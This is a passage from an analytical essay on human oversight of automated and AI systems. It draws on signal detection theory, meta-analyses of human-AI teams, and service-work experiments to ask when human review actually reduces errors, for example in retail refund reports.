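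People who answer a question before seeing a machine's answer must still decide whether to switch when the two differ. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 27 participants who answered first and then saw the AI's answer, which differed from theirs in 206 trials. With each step up a five-point scale of confidence in their own answer, participants' odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42 percent (odds ratio 0.58). If someone at level 3 had an even chance of switching, the chance would be about 37 percent at level 4 and 25 percent at level 5. The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so confidence made people keep wrong answers as well as right ones. The analysis was exploratory, the sample was small, and the comparison was between levels of confidence rather than the order in which people saw the answers. But it suggests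 that judging first protects people from a machine's errors only to the extent that they can tell when their own answers are right.

Asking people to question an output may be more practical than asking them to produce one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with AI-assisted writing, which is closer to the retail employee's work. Having people examine the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. Participants found what-if questions more helpful for giving the AI feedback, but these were less effective. People who changed their minds more often were not always more accurate, so an employer cannot judge such a technique by how many edits people make.

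An employee who had to write a full refund report before seeing the software's version would save no time. But listing the missing or faulty items in the request first would take a few seconds and be enough to catch the error about the charger.

### Showing how sure the machine is

People who know only a machine's overall reliability know how often it is wrong, but not when. A display that estimates the machine's confidence in each case should help them decide where to look, and so help them detect and diagnose errors. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with a decision aid for aircraft icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence.

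Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, so the display helped with compensation too. The pilots had a second source of evidence as well, since a wrong response to ice soon affects how the plane flies.

People who use AI advice often have no such second source. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which confidence scores made users accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as intended. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. In another study it describes, hedged wording had the same effect as the manager's memo, reducing both users' confidence and their acceptance of the AI's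 answers without improving accuracy.

A confidence display can also influence how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in those decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were about a quarter of a point higher when the AI was very certain than when it was less certain, but only about 0.14 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty made no difference. *AI, Take the Wheel*, however, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

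### Which remedies need an answer key?

Some of these remedies work only if somebody knows which outputs are wrong. Bahner and colleagues, for example, could give feedback because they had programmed the faults themselves. Other remedies can be used without that knowledge.

| Remedy | What needs a known answer |
|---|---|
| Practice with failures | The planted errors and the feedback on each |
| A lesson on omission and commission errors | Nothing, though real examples would need one |
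| Accountability for accuracy | The later verdict on each decision |
| A second person | Nothing |
| Leaving the decision to the person | Nothing |
| Periods of manual work | Feedback on the person's own work |
| Transparency | Nothing beyond an accurate record of what the machine did |
| Judging first | Nothing, though a disagreement does not show who is wrong |
| Confidence displays | The past outputs used to set the confidence figures |

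The figures on a confidence display have to match the machine's record, so about 80 percent of the outputs rated at 80 percent should turn out to be right. Only someone who can mark past outputs as right or wrong can test this. In a plant or an aircraft, the physical process often shows whether an output was right. For example, if a repair order names the wrong valve, the leak continues after the repair.

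A shop that plants reports with a missing charger to see how many come back can also use them to train employees and tell each one what they missed. For replies that are too cold in tone, the manager's opinion would have to serve as the answer key, so holding employees accountable for accuracy would mean holding them accountable for agreeing with the manager. The shop could still ask employees to judge first or show them the information the software used. But to find out whether either step made employees better at telling wrong replies from acceptable ones, it would have to calculate d′, which requires knowing which replies were wrong.

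## What makes an error well defined, and how do service tasks differ?

People cannot always settle whether an output is wrong, so not every error is well defined. The test of a well-defined error, that someone can show it against an agreed standard with evidence the overseer can get in time, combines requirements that can fail separately. It also leaves out whether people can learn to spot the error and put it right. A fuller definition has five conditions:

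- People agree on a standard of correctness.
- The overseer can get evidence that does not come from the machine's own output.
- Errors of this kind have a recognisable pattern.
- Overseers get feedback soon enough, and clear enough, to learn from it.
- The overseer has the time, authority and means to correct the error.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Without a standard, nobody can show that an output is wrong. Even with one, the overseer can't show it without independent evidence. Overseers can get better at finding errors if the errors have a recognisable pattern and feedback is prompt. They need time, authority and means to act on the errors they find.

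### An agreed standard

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it. The next four require that the solver can represent the whole problem, including its starting point and goal, every possible step, all the relevant knowledge, and the effects of any action on the outside world. The last is that all this takes only a practical amount of computation and search.

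Simon was asking which problems computers could solve, but an overseer has to check a solution, which can be much easier than finding one. A mechanical proof checker can test a finished proof, for example, even when finding that proof took great ingenuity. An ill-structured task can also produce well-defined errors. Designing a house is ill structured, in Simon's view, because the architect starts without a definite test of a good design, but anyone can see that a roof leaks.

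Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and thought problems mostly become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver. In chess, the best move is well defined in principle, but finding it takes too much computation, so the programs of his day maximised an approximate score instead. The highest-scoring move could still be far from the move that would win.

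A shop can make errors in goodwill payments well defined by replacing employees' judgement with a tariff, such as £5 for each day's delay. Any departure from the tariff is then an error, which a manager can check for. But this check doesn't show whether the amount was right, because the shop could follow the tariff exactly and still lose a customer it wanted to keep.

Where there is no rule, the opinion of experienced colleagues may have to serve as the standard. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how researchers identify expert fire commanders this way, for example when colleagues agree that a fire would have spread less under one commander than under another. This standard requires a consensus and evidence that the consensus reflects real success.

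A shop can test for consensus by asking two employees to judge the same replies separately. Simple agreement is a misleading measure, because two people who rarely object to anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two employees each mark 20 of the same 100 replies as too cold, and they give the same verdict on 76. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68 percent, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.32, or 0.25. They both object to only eight replies. A manager who treated either employee's verdicts as correct would mark the other wrong on 12 of the 20 replies they objected to.

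The same person can also judge the same case differently at different times. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test profiles. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, and Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent. If an employee would reject a reply on Monday but pass the same reply on Thursday, the standard is not stable enough to show that either decision was an error.

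### Evidence that does not come from the machine

The plant readings and the customer's original request both provide independent evidence. But if the shop's software also extracts a list of "key facts" and the employee sees only that list, the charger may be missing from both the list and the report, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

The evidence must also indicate the right answer reliably. Kahneman and Klein call an environment "high-validity" if identifiable cues have stable relationships to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. Lending has a clear standard, since a borrower either repays or doesn't, but a loan officer has only weak evidence of which applicants will default. Kahneman and Klein recommend leaving this decision to algorithms, which detect weak cues better than people do and apply them consistently.

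In a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, mechanical predictions were more accurate than people's in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. Someone who corrects such predictions one at a time may therefore make them worse.

According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms also do better than people in highly predictable work, because even occasional lapses of attention are enough to make a person less accurate than the algorithm. The two situations need different remedies, because paying closer attention helps someone who could have seen the error but didn't look, but it doesn't help when the evidence is missing from a loan application.

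### A pattern and feedback to learn it from

Kahneman and Klein treat experts' intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue brings stored knowledge to mind. In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Interviewers asked about specific incidents and identified the cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So errors can have a recognisable pattern even if nobody has written it down.

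Learning such patterns takes long practice and rapid, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. An employee who believes that angry customers never come back could make a similar mistake. If the employee offers them only £2, most will probably leave, and the employee will feel more certain.

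Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Decision researchers had mostly chosen fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers had chosen static ones, such as physics. Summarising his findings, Kahneman and Klein list livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts among the experts who performed well, and stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and college admissions officers among those who performed poorly.

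Accountants and insurance analysts do office work, so these results do not simply favour technical occupations. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they were skilled at some tasks and not others. For instance, auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule.

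An employer therefore can't rely on someone's years in a job, or on their confidence, to tell whether they will recognise a particular kind of error. Financial analysts, for example, may gain confidence from plentiful feedback on short-term judgements and carry that confidence over to long-term ones, on which feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

### Time, authority and means

An employee may know exactly what is wrong with a report but be unable to fix it if the screen offers only "accept" and "reject". Other designs let the employee make corrections. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, examined vendors' documentation for three customer service platforms and found six ways of dividing work between employees and AI. In one of these, the AI drafts a complete reply and a person must approve it. Salesforce's version lets the employee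 send the draft with one click or edit it first.

Employees can correct an error by editing the text, but editing takes longer than clicking to approve it. An employee with four minutes per customer may fix a wrong date but leave a paragraph that sounds cold. Vendors' documentation describes what employees can do, so it doesn't show how often they edit.

Employees may also lack the authority to correct some errors. For example, if they can change the wording of a reply but need a manager's consent to pay more than £20, they can correct an unkind sentence on their own but can't raise an unfairly low payment of £20.

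### What sets service tasks apart

Customers take part in service tasks, so employees depend on them for some of the evidence. A customer asking for a refund may forget to mention a missing charger, call it by the wrong name or claim that it was missing when it was in the box. A refund report can therefore match the customer's request and still be wrong about the contents. The employee can check the report against the request by reading them, but may never find out what was in the box.

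Cases also vary more in service work than on a production line. In 1967 the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed comparing organisations by two properties of their work. Talking About Organizations' *Comparative Analysis of Organizations* summarises these as variability (how far the work follows routine procedures) and analysability (how far standards can settle the exceptional cases). Analysability matters more for oversight. Refund requests can differ in many ways, but the employee checks each report by the same method, looking for every item in the request. Perrow used the term "engineering" for work with many exceptions that people can still analyse.

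Goals often conflict in service work. A shop may want to keep an angry customer, treat other customers equally, limit its costs and avoid rewarding people for shouting. Engineers face conflicts too. Simon quotes an account of how some fourteen navy departments settled the final details of a battleship's design. Their requirements overlapped, and they had to agree at conferences on the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value. But once they had approved the drawings, a builder could check a gun's position against them. An employee who handles complaints may have to find a new compromise for each customer without a comparable standard to check it against.

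Finally, the quality of a service depends partly on the customer's judgement. An architect's client states a budget and the number of rooms, but Simon observes that even a long dialogue between client and architect leaves the goals incompletely specified. Customers can give feedback quickly, because someone who finds a reply insulting may answer within minutes, but that feedback is often unclear. Two customers may react differently to the same words, and many who are unhappy never write back.

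These features are common in service work, but not every task has all of them to the same degree. In one of Wulf and colleagues' examples, a support engineer tries to find out why a machine has failed by talking to its operator, a customer who supplies much of the evidence. But if the engineer recommends the wrong repair, the machine will probably still not work, and both of them will know.

### Four cases

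The table applies the five conditions to two errors from engineering and two from service work.

| Condition | A sensor contradicted by a second gauge | A refund summary that omits a missing charger | A goodwill payment to an angry customer | An unfamiliar plant disturbance with several faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | The true pressure | The customer's request | None, because the shop's goals conflict | Safe limits, but no agreed best response |
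| Independent evidence | The second gauge | The original request | The complaint and purchase history, which do not determine an amount | Readings that several faults affect at once |
| Recognisable pattern | Two readings drift apart | An item is in the request but not in the report | Weak | None that the crew has met before |
| Prompt, clear feedback | A test of the sensor | Possible if the shop arranges it | Ambiguous | Often too late to use |
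| Time, authority and means | Usually | Enough to reject the report | Up to a spending limit | Perhaps only minutes |

The sensor error is well defined, but when two gauges disagree, the operator knows only that at least one is wrong. The operator needs a third reading, or a related quantity such as flow, to tell which. The gauges must also be independent, since a shared power supply could make both fail together.

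The missing charger is also a well-defined error. It mainly lacks feedback, because an employee who approves the faulty report may never learn of the mistake. The shop can provide this feedback, since anyone can check whether the employee decided correctly by comparing the report with the request.

No such comparison would show whether the goodwill payment was the right amount, because nobody sees what would have happened with a different one. If the employee pays £30 and the customer stays, £10 might have been enough, and if the customer leaves, £50 might not have helped either. The employee can still make well-defined errors, such as paying the wrong person or exceeding the spending limit.

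The plant disturbance is an engineering problem, and physical laws determine its outcome, but that does not help a crew who cannot predict it in time. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. Even experienced firefighters have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves, though they may recognise that the situation is unusual, which Kahneman and Klein consider a mark of real expertise. Parts of the plant disturbance may also be easy to check, such as whether a particular valve is open. Simon described chess and house design as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large, and this is also true of the disturbance.

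So the line between well-defined and ill-defined errors runs through both engineering and service work, and sometimes through a single case.

### Judging whether a result holds elsewhere

To judge whether a result will hold in another setting, experimenters can compare the people, treatment, outcome and context in the two settings. In the life-support plant, engineering students use an aid that raises alarms and diagnoses faults, and the outcome is wrong repair orders. In the shop, retail staff use software that writes reports, and the outcome is wrong approvals. The contexts differ in length of service, workload, stakes and much else.

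A difference matters only if it changes the size or direction of the effect. Suppose a lesson on automation errors raises the share of errors that new staff catch by 20 percentage points, and the share that experienced staff catch by 5 points. An experiment with only new staff would find a gain of 20 points. In a shop where a quarter of the staff are new, the expected gain would be 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5, or about 9 points. If the lesson helped both groups equally, the difference in experience would not matter.

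How much experience matters may depend on the task. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* proposes that experts have the greatest advantage over novices when a problem is moderately structured, and the least when it is very well or very poorly structured. In its experiment, which used a moderately ill-structured problem, experts used fewer but more informative pieces of evidence than novices and judged more accurately. If the proposal is right, students are reasonable substitutes for staff in a study of missing chargers, but poor ones in a study of complaints that take some experience to interpret.

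A mismatch in outcomes is harder to adjust for. An experimenter can count wrong repair orders in a plant and wrong approvals of refund reports in a shop, and both counts measure how many errors people let through. But the experimenter can't count wrong goodwill payments until someone decides which ones were wrong.

Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) raised similar doubts about office software that carries out steps in a business process. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, they reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that the findings do not transfer directly to such software, because most of the research concerns people who control complex technical systems, often in emergencies. They still argued that office staff, like operators, need to understand and trust the automation. They also identified a difficulty specific to offices, where the division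 of labour already prevents staff from understanding the whole process. Their review produced research questions for office work but did not test any of the findings there.

### Predictions

The five conditions suggest which engineering findings should carry over to work where one of them is missing.

| Missing condition | Should still hold | Should no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | A machine's proposal influences what people decide | Practice with planted errors makes people better judges |
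| Independent evidence | People follow wrong outputs | People without the machine's help get nearly every case right |
| Recognisable pattern | People check less after a run of correct outputs | Practice with past errors helps people catch the next one |
| Prompt, clear feedback | People check less after a run of correct outputs | Experiencing a failure makes people check more |
| Time, authority or means | People notice errors about as often as they otherwise would | Noticing more errors means that fewer get through |

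The prediction about influence can be tested even where nobody knows the right answer. Kahneman and Klein describe the anchoring effect, in which an arbitrary number shifts people's estimates. If one group is first asked whether the average German car costs more than $100,000, and another whether it costs more than $30,000, their estimates of the average price can be expected to differ by as much as half the gap, or $35,000. If proposed goodwill payments work the same way, then for the same complaint, employees who see a proposal of £40 would pay up to £15 more than employees who see £10. A shop could measure this by varying the proposal at random. The result would show how strongly the software influences employees, but not whether they would pay better amounts without it.

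Without independent evidence, telling employees to be more careful should make them reject more outputs, both right and wrong, without improving their sensitivity (their ability to tell the two apart). Giving them the customer's original words should improve sensitivity. If telling them to be more careful improves it just as much, they already had the evidence but were not using it.

Missing feedback should have little effect at first, but its effect should grow over an employee's first months. Unlike the plant students, who learned from a missed alarm, an employee who never hears about a faulty report cannot learn from it. Long-serving employees should therefore catch no more of these errors than new employees do, although they may feel more confident.

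When an error meets all five conditions, both the failures and the remedies found in engineering should carry over to service work. Employees are likely to overlook missing chargers when the software is usually right and they have other work to do, and practice with planted omissions should help them notice more. If the division between engineering and service matters more than these conditions, findings from control rooms should apply to crews facing an unfamiliar disturbance but not to employees checking refund reports.

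## When does a human check reduce errors overall?

A reviewer who corrects wrong outputs will also change some right ones, so a check can create more errors than it removes. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An organisation has to count the harmful changes as well as the helpful ones to find out whether a check meets that standard.

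### Evidence and thresholds

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people distinguish two kinds of thing that can look alike. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the example of a scowl, which may mean anger or concentration. If an observer rated faces by how strongly they scowl, the angry faces would score higher on average than the concentrating ones, but their scores would overlap, so any cut-off the observer chose would misclassify some faces.

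When a person reviews a machine's outputs, the score is how suspicious each output looks, and the reviewer objects to every output that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (H), the share of wrong outputs they object to, and the false-alarm rate (F), the share of right outputs they object to. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average scores of wrong and right outputs. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and d′ is measured in standard deviations.

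Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

### Repairs and new errors

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, and c the probability that a reviewer who catches an error repairs it properly. Among N outputs, review repairs N × p × H × c errors. If every objection to a right output makes it wrong, review also creates N × (1 − p) × F errors. It therefore lowers the number of errors only if

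p × H × c > (1 − p) × F.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 automated decisions are wrong, and a reviewer correctly repairs every error they catch (c = 1). There are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces errors overall only if H is more than 49 times F. A reviewer with H = .80 and F = .02 increases errors despite sounding competent, because .80 is only 40 times .02. This reviewer repairs 160 errors but spoils 196 right decisions, which leaves 236 wrong decisions instead of 200. With the same hit rate and F = .005, a reviewer spoils only 49 right decisions and leaves 89 wrong.

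The first reviewer judges 97.6 percent of the decisions correctly, slightly less than the 98 percent that someone would get right by approving everything without reading it.

An organisation can test the condition by rechecking only the decisions that the reviewer changed. It doesn't need to count the errors the reviewer missed, because those would have gone through without the review too. Review lowers the number of errors if the reviewer corrected more wrong decisions than they made right decisions wrong. The first reviewer changed 356 decisions, and only 45 percent of the changes were improvements. The number of changes alone doesn't show whether review reduced errors, since a reviewer who corrected 190 errors and made 166 right decisions wrong would also have changed 356, but would have left only 176 wrong.

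Good detection helps less when repairs are poor. If the reviewer with F = .005 repaired only 60 percent of the errors they caught, 153 decisions would be wrong instead of 89. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in US food benefits, with AI flagging cases for people to correct. With AI flags and ordinary review combined, 27 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected every real error that the AI flagged, and 24 did when they corrected 60 percent. Lowering the AI's detection rate from 100 to 60 percent had nearly the same effect, reducing the number from 27 to 25. The two effects are similar, as the condition would suggest, because it multiplies the detection rate by the repair rate.

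### Choosing the threshold

The reviewer who left 236 decisions wrong could do much better without becoming any more perceptive. Their H and F give a d′ of about 2.9. To leave as few errors as possible, they should object only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. In the model with equal bell curves, this puts the threshold at

d′/2 + ln(49)/d′

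standard deviations above the average right decision, or about 2.8. The reviewer would then catch only 109 errors but spoil just 26 right decisions, leaving 117 wrong.

| Reviewer | d′ | Errors repaired | Right decisions spoiled | Decisions left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| H = .80, F = .02 | 2.9 | 160 | 196 | 236 |
| Same sensitivity, best threshold | 2.9 | 109 | 26 | 117 |
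| H = .80, F = .005 | 3.4 | 160 | 49 | 89 |
| Same sensitivity, best threshold | 3.4 | 142 | 22 | 80 |
| Weak reviewer, best threshold | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 197.5 |
| Weak reviewer, if a missed error costs 20 times as much | 1.5 | 112 | 871 | 959 |

At a d′ of 1.5, the best policy is to approve almost everything, and review barely reduces errors. If the weak reviewer objected to just 5 percent of correct decisions, about 600 decisions would end up wrong.

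However, the two kinds of error may not deserve equal weight. Suppose a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrongly changed decision. The weak reviewer should then object whenever the evidence is at least 49/20, or 2.45, times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. The reviewer then catches about 112 errors and wrongly changes about 870 decisions. The number of wrong decisions rises almost fivefold, but total harm falls from 4,000 units to about 2,630, where one unit is the harm from one wrongly changed decision. Whether the same reviewer is nearly useless or quite valuable therefore depends on the ratio of the two harms, which somebody has to choose.

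Reviewing also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition that includes this cost. If an output has probability q of being right, an error costs L, a check costs k and a share r of checked outputs are still wrong, then checking pays when

k + r × L < (1 − q) × L.

In the illustration, the reviewer who leaves 89 errors reduces the error rate from 2 to 0.89 percent. If every error costs £20, the check is worth at most 22p per decision, which pays for about a minute of work at £13 an hour.

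Real reviewers are unlikely to find the best threshold. It depends on how common errors are, how good or bad each outcome is, and how alike right and wrong outputs look. According to a model described in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, people set poor thresholds when they misjudge any of these. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites research suggesting that people who get a diagnosis from an automated aid shift their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. The table's results for the best thresholds are therefore upper limits on what reviewers with the same sensitivity could achieve.

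The machine's advice may also change what evidence people accept as sufficient. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two ways of presenting AI support can produce similar overall performance but different patterns of error. An organisation that compares only accuracy would miss this difference, even if one design led to far more of the serious errors.

### When the machine has a threshold too

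An alarm also has a threshold, the amount of evidence of trouble needed to set it off. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator in a factory, cockpit or control room who examines the evidence when an automated monitor raises an alert. The operator and the monitor receive imperfect, partly overlapping information about the same process.

Designers usually chose the alarm threshold that gave the monitor alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the operator and monitor together. How carefully operators examine an alert depends on how many they get and what else they have to do, so changing the threshold also changes the operator's behaviour. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload.

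In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe cite a further result from that analysis, which is that a person and machine together may do better than the person alone only if the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Their own experiments suggest otherwise. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course, with an alert that was right 75 percent of the time. In one experiment the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events, and in the other, 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better when using it.

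The frequency of conflicts may explain much of this disagreement. More than half of the events in the experiments were conflicts, so 42 of the 58 alerts from the more sensitive setting were genuine. If only one event in 100 were a conflict, the same setting would produce about 50 false alarms for every genuine alert, and pilots would have good reason to ignore its alerts.

A machine's threshold also affects which errors reach the reviewer. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who checked matches made by commercial face recognition systems. Even untrained reviewers removed a significant share of the false matches. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for reviewers to detect, presumably because the two faces looked more alike. A better machine can therefore make review less useful, both by lowering p and by leaving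 errors that people are less able to detect.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The condition assumes that an objection to a correct output makes it wrong. That holds when a reviewer reverses a correct yes-or-no decision, but a retail employee who sends back an accurate refund report may only cause a delay. In that case, F should include only the objections that lead to a worse result, and the delay should be counted with the costs.

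The bell curves are a simplification too. Wrong refund reports might form two groups rather than one, some with an obviously impossible date and others with a subtle omission. H and F can also change with workload and with the error rate itself, since people tend to overlook errors they rarely see. An organisation that measures H in a test where one report in ten is wrong can't assume that H will be the same when one in 50 is wrong.

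A more basic assumption of standard signal detection theory is that every output is either right or wrong. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, let a case belong to both categories to some degree, so a reply to a customer could count as 0.3 wrong. That suits a reply that is slightly too cold, but someone still has to justify the figure of 0.3.

H and F cannot be measured when nobody can say which decisions were wrong, and rechecking the changed decisions does not help. Suppose a manager reviews 100 goodwill payments that employees changed and approves of 60 changes, while another manager approves of only 40. The employees reduced errors overall by the first manager's standard but increased them by the second's. Langer and colleagues similarly argue that people can detect unfairness only relative to a chosen standard of fairness. An organisation can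 adopt a standard, such as a tariff for goodwill payments, and calculate H and F from it, but the results only show how well people follow that standard.

### What experiments with people and AI have found

Experimenters usually know the right answers, so they can compare a person and an AI system working together with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

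These averages combine opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles approval by a reviewer.

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

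| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people spoiled four more answers than they repaired, whereas with the birds they repaired 17 more than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The condition for useful review doesn't strictly require skill at the task, because someone may recognise a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. But people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for checking the AI's answer.

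The AI in these experiments was wrong in 27 percent of cases, so H had to be only about 2.7 times F for people to reduce errors overall. The hotel reviewers still did not reach that ratio. Many organisations would expect far fewer errors from software they use. In the illustration, where the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, H has to be more than 49 times F.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and humans audited only 30 papers at each step, so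 some of the data may be wrong. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so a negative g does not always mean more errors.

Both analyses suggest that dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person recheck all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone was not significant (g = 0.22). In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than those without it (p = .031). That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, such as how suitable their tasks were for dividing.

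## How well do service workers check AI-written output?

Researchers who study AI in service work mostly measure working speed and customer satisfaction, which don't show whether staff catch the software's errors. The refund report with the missing charger comes from one of six experiments in which Le and Kunz planted errors in AI-written output and asked people whether they would use it. They recruited 1,370 people online, including 160 who worked in retail.

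### Six tasks with planted errors

In each experiment, participants imagined themselves in a service job and read facts about a case. Those in the high-accountability group were told to verify the AI's output thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. Those in the low-accountability group were told to do only basic verification, and the output could go out without a manager's review. Participants then saw the output, which Le and Kunz had written to contradict the facts or leave one out.

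| Study | Task | Planted error | People analysed | Link between low accountability and complacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Approve four social media posts for a clothes shop | One post gives the opening hours as 24/7, and another offers free shipping on all orders instead of those over $50 | 200 | 0.30 |
| 1B | Compile a report on customer feedback (retail employees) | The report says customers liked the colour options, which no review mentioned | 160 | 0.20 |
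| 2 | Approve a car dealer's promotional email | The email extends an online-only offer to the showroom | 239 | 0.29 |
| 3 | Process a refund request | The report omits the missing charger | 279 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Schedule a clinic's appointments | The schedule omits a break the doctor asked for | 250 | 0.14 |
| 5 | Answer a warranty claim | The letter blames the customer's power supply, although a diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the television | 241 | 0.31 |

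The last column comes from the simplest regression in each study. A value of 0.30 means that participants who rated their accountability for checking one point lower scored 0.30 points higher on complacency. All six associations are statistically significant but modest. Accountability explained about 6 percent of the variation in complacency among the retail employees.

### Does accountability reduce complacency?

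In a post about the research, Kunz and Le call the absence of accountability the primary driver of complacency. The experiments could have tested this directly, because participants were randomly assigned their instructions. But the regressions appear to use participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt instead of the assigned instructions. Le and Kunz mention reversing these ratings before the analysis, and the published standard errors are consistent with the regressions using them. In the car dealer experiment, the published standard error is 0.04, whereas a regression on the assigned instruction, coded 0 or 1, would have a standard error of about 0.18.

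Using the ratings gives up the main advantage of random assignment, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions. The engineering studies had the same problem. Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but imposing accountability had no significant effect.

Some of the instructions also did little to change how accountable people felt. In the experiment with social media posts, the average rating was 6.07 in the high-accountability group and 5.63 in the other. If each extra point of felt accountability reduces complacency by the estimated 0.30 points, the instruction would have lowered complacency by about 0.13 points (0.44 × 0.30), which an experiment with 200 people would probably not detect. In the car dealer experiment, the ratings were 6.32 and 3.56. The same calculation gives 0.80 points, which should be clear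 in a direct comparison of the two groups. Le and Kunz do not report that comparison for any of the experiments.

Even a clear difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, because the instructions simultaneously varied how thoroughly participants were supposed to check, whether a manager would look at the result and whether participants had to justify themselves. Participants who were asked for only basic verification and then checked less were partly following instructions. Le and Kunz define complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output, which differs from checking less than the software's reliability and the stakes warrant. An employer who asks for only a basic check has also decided how much checking the work warrants.

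### Accepting wrong outputs

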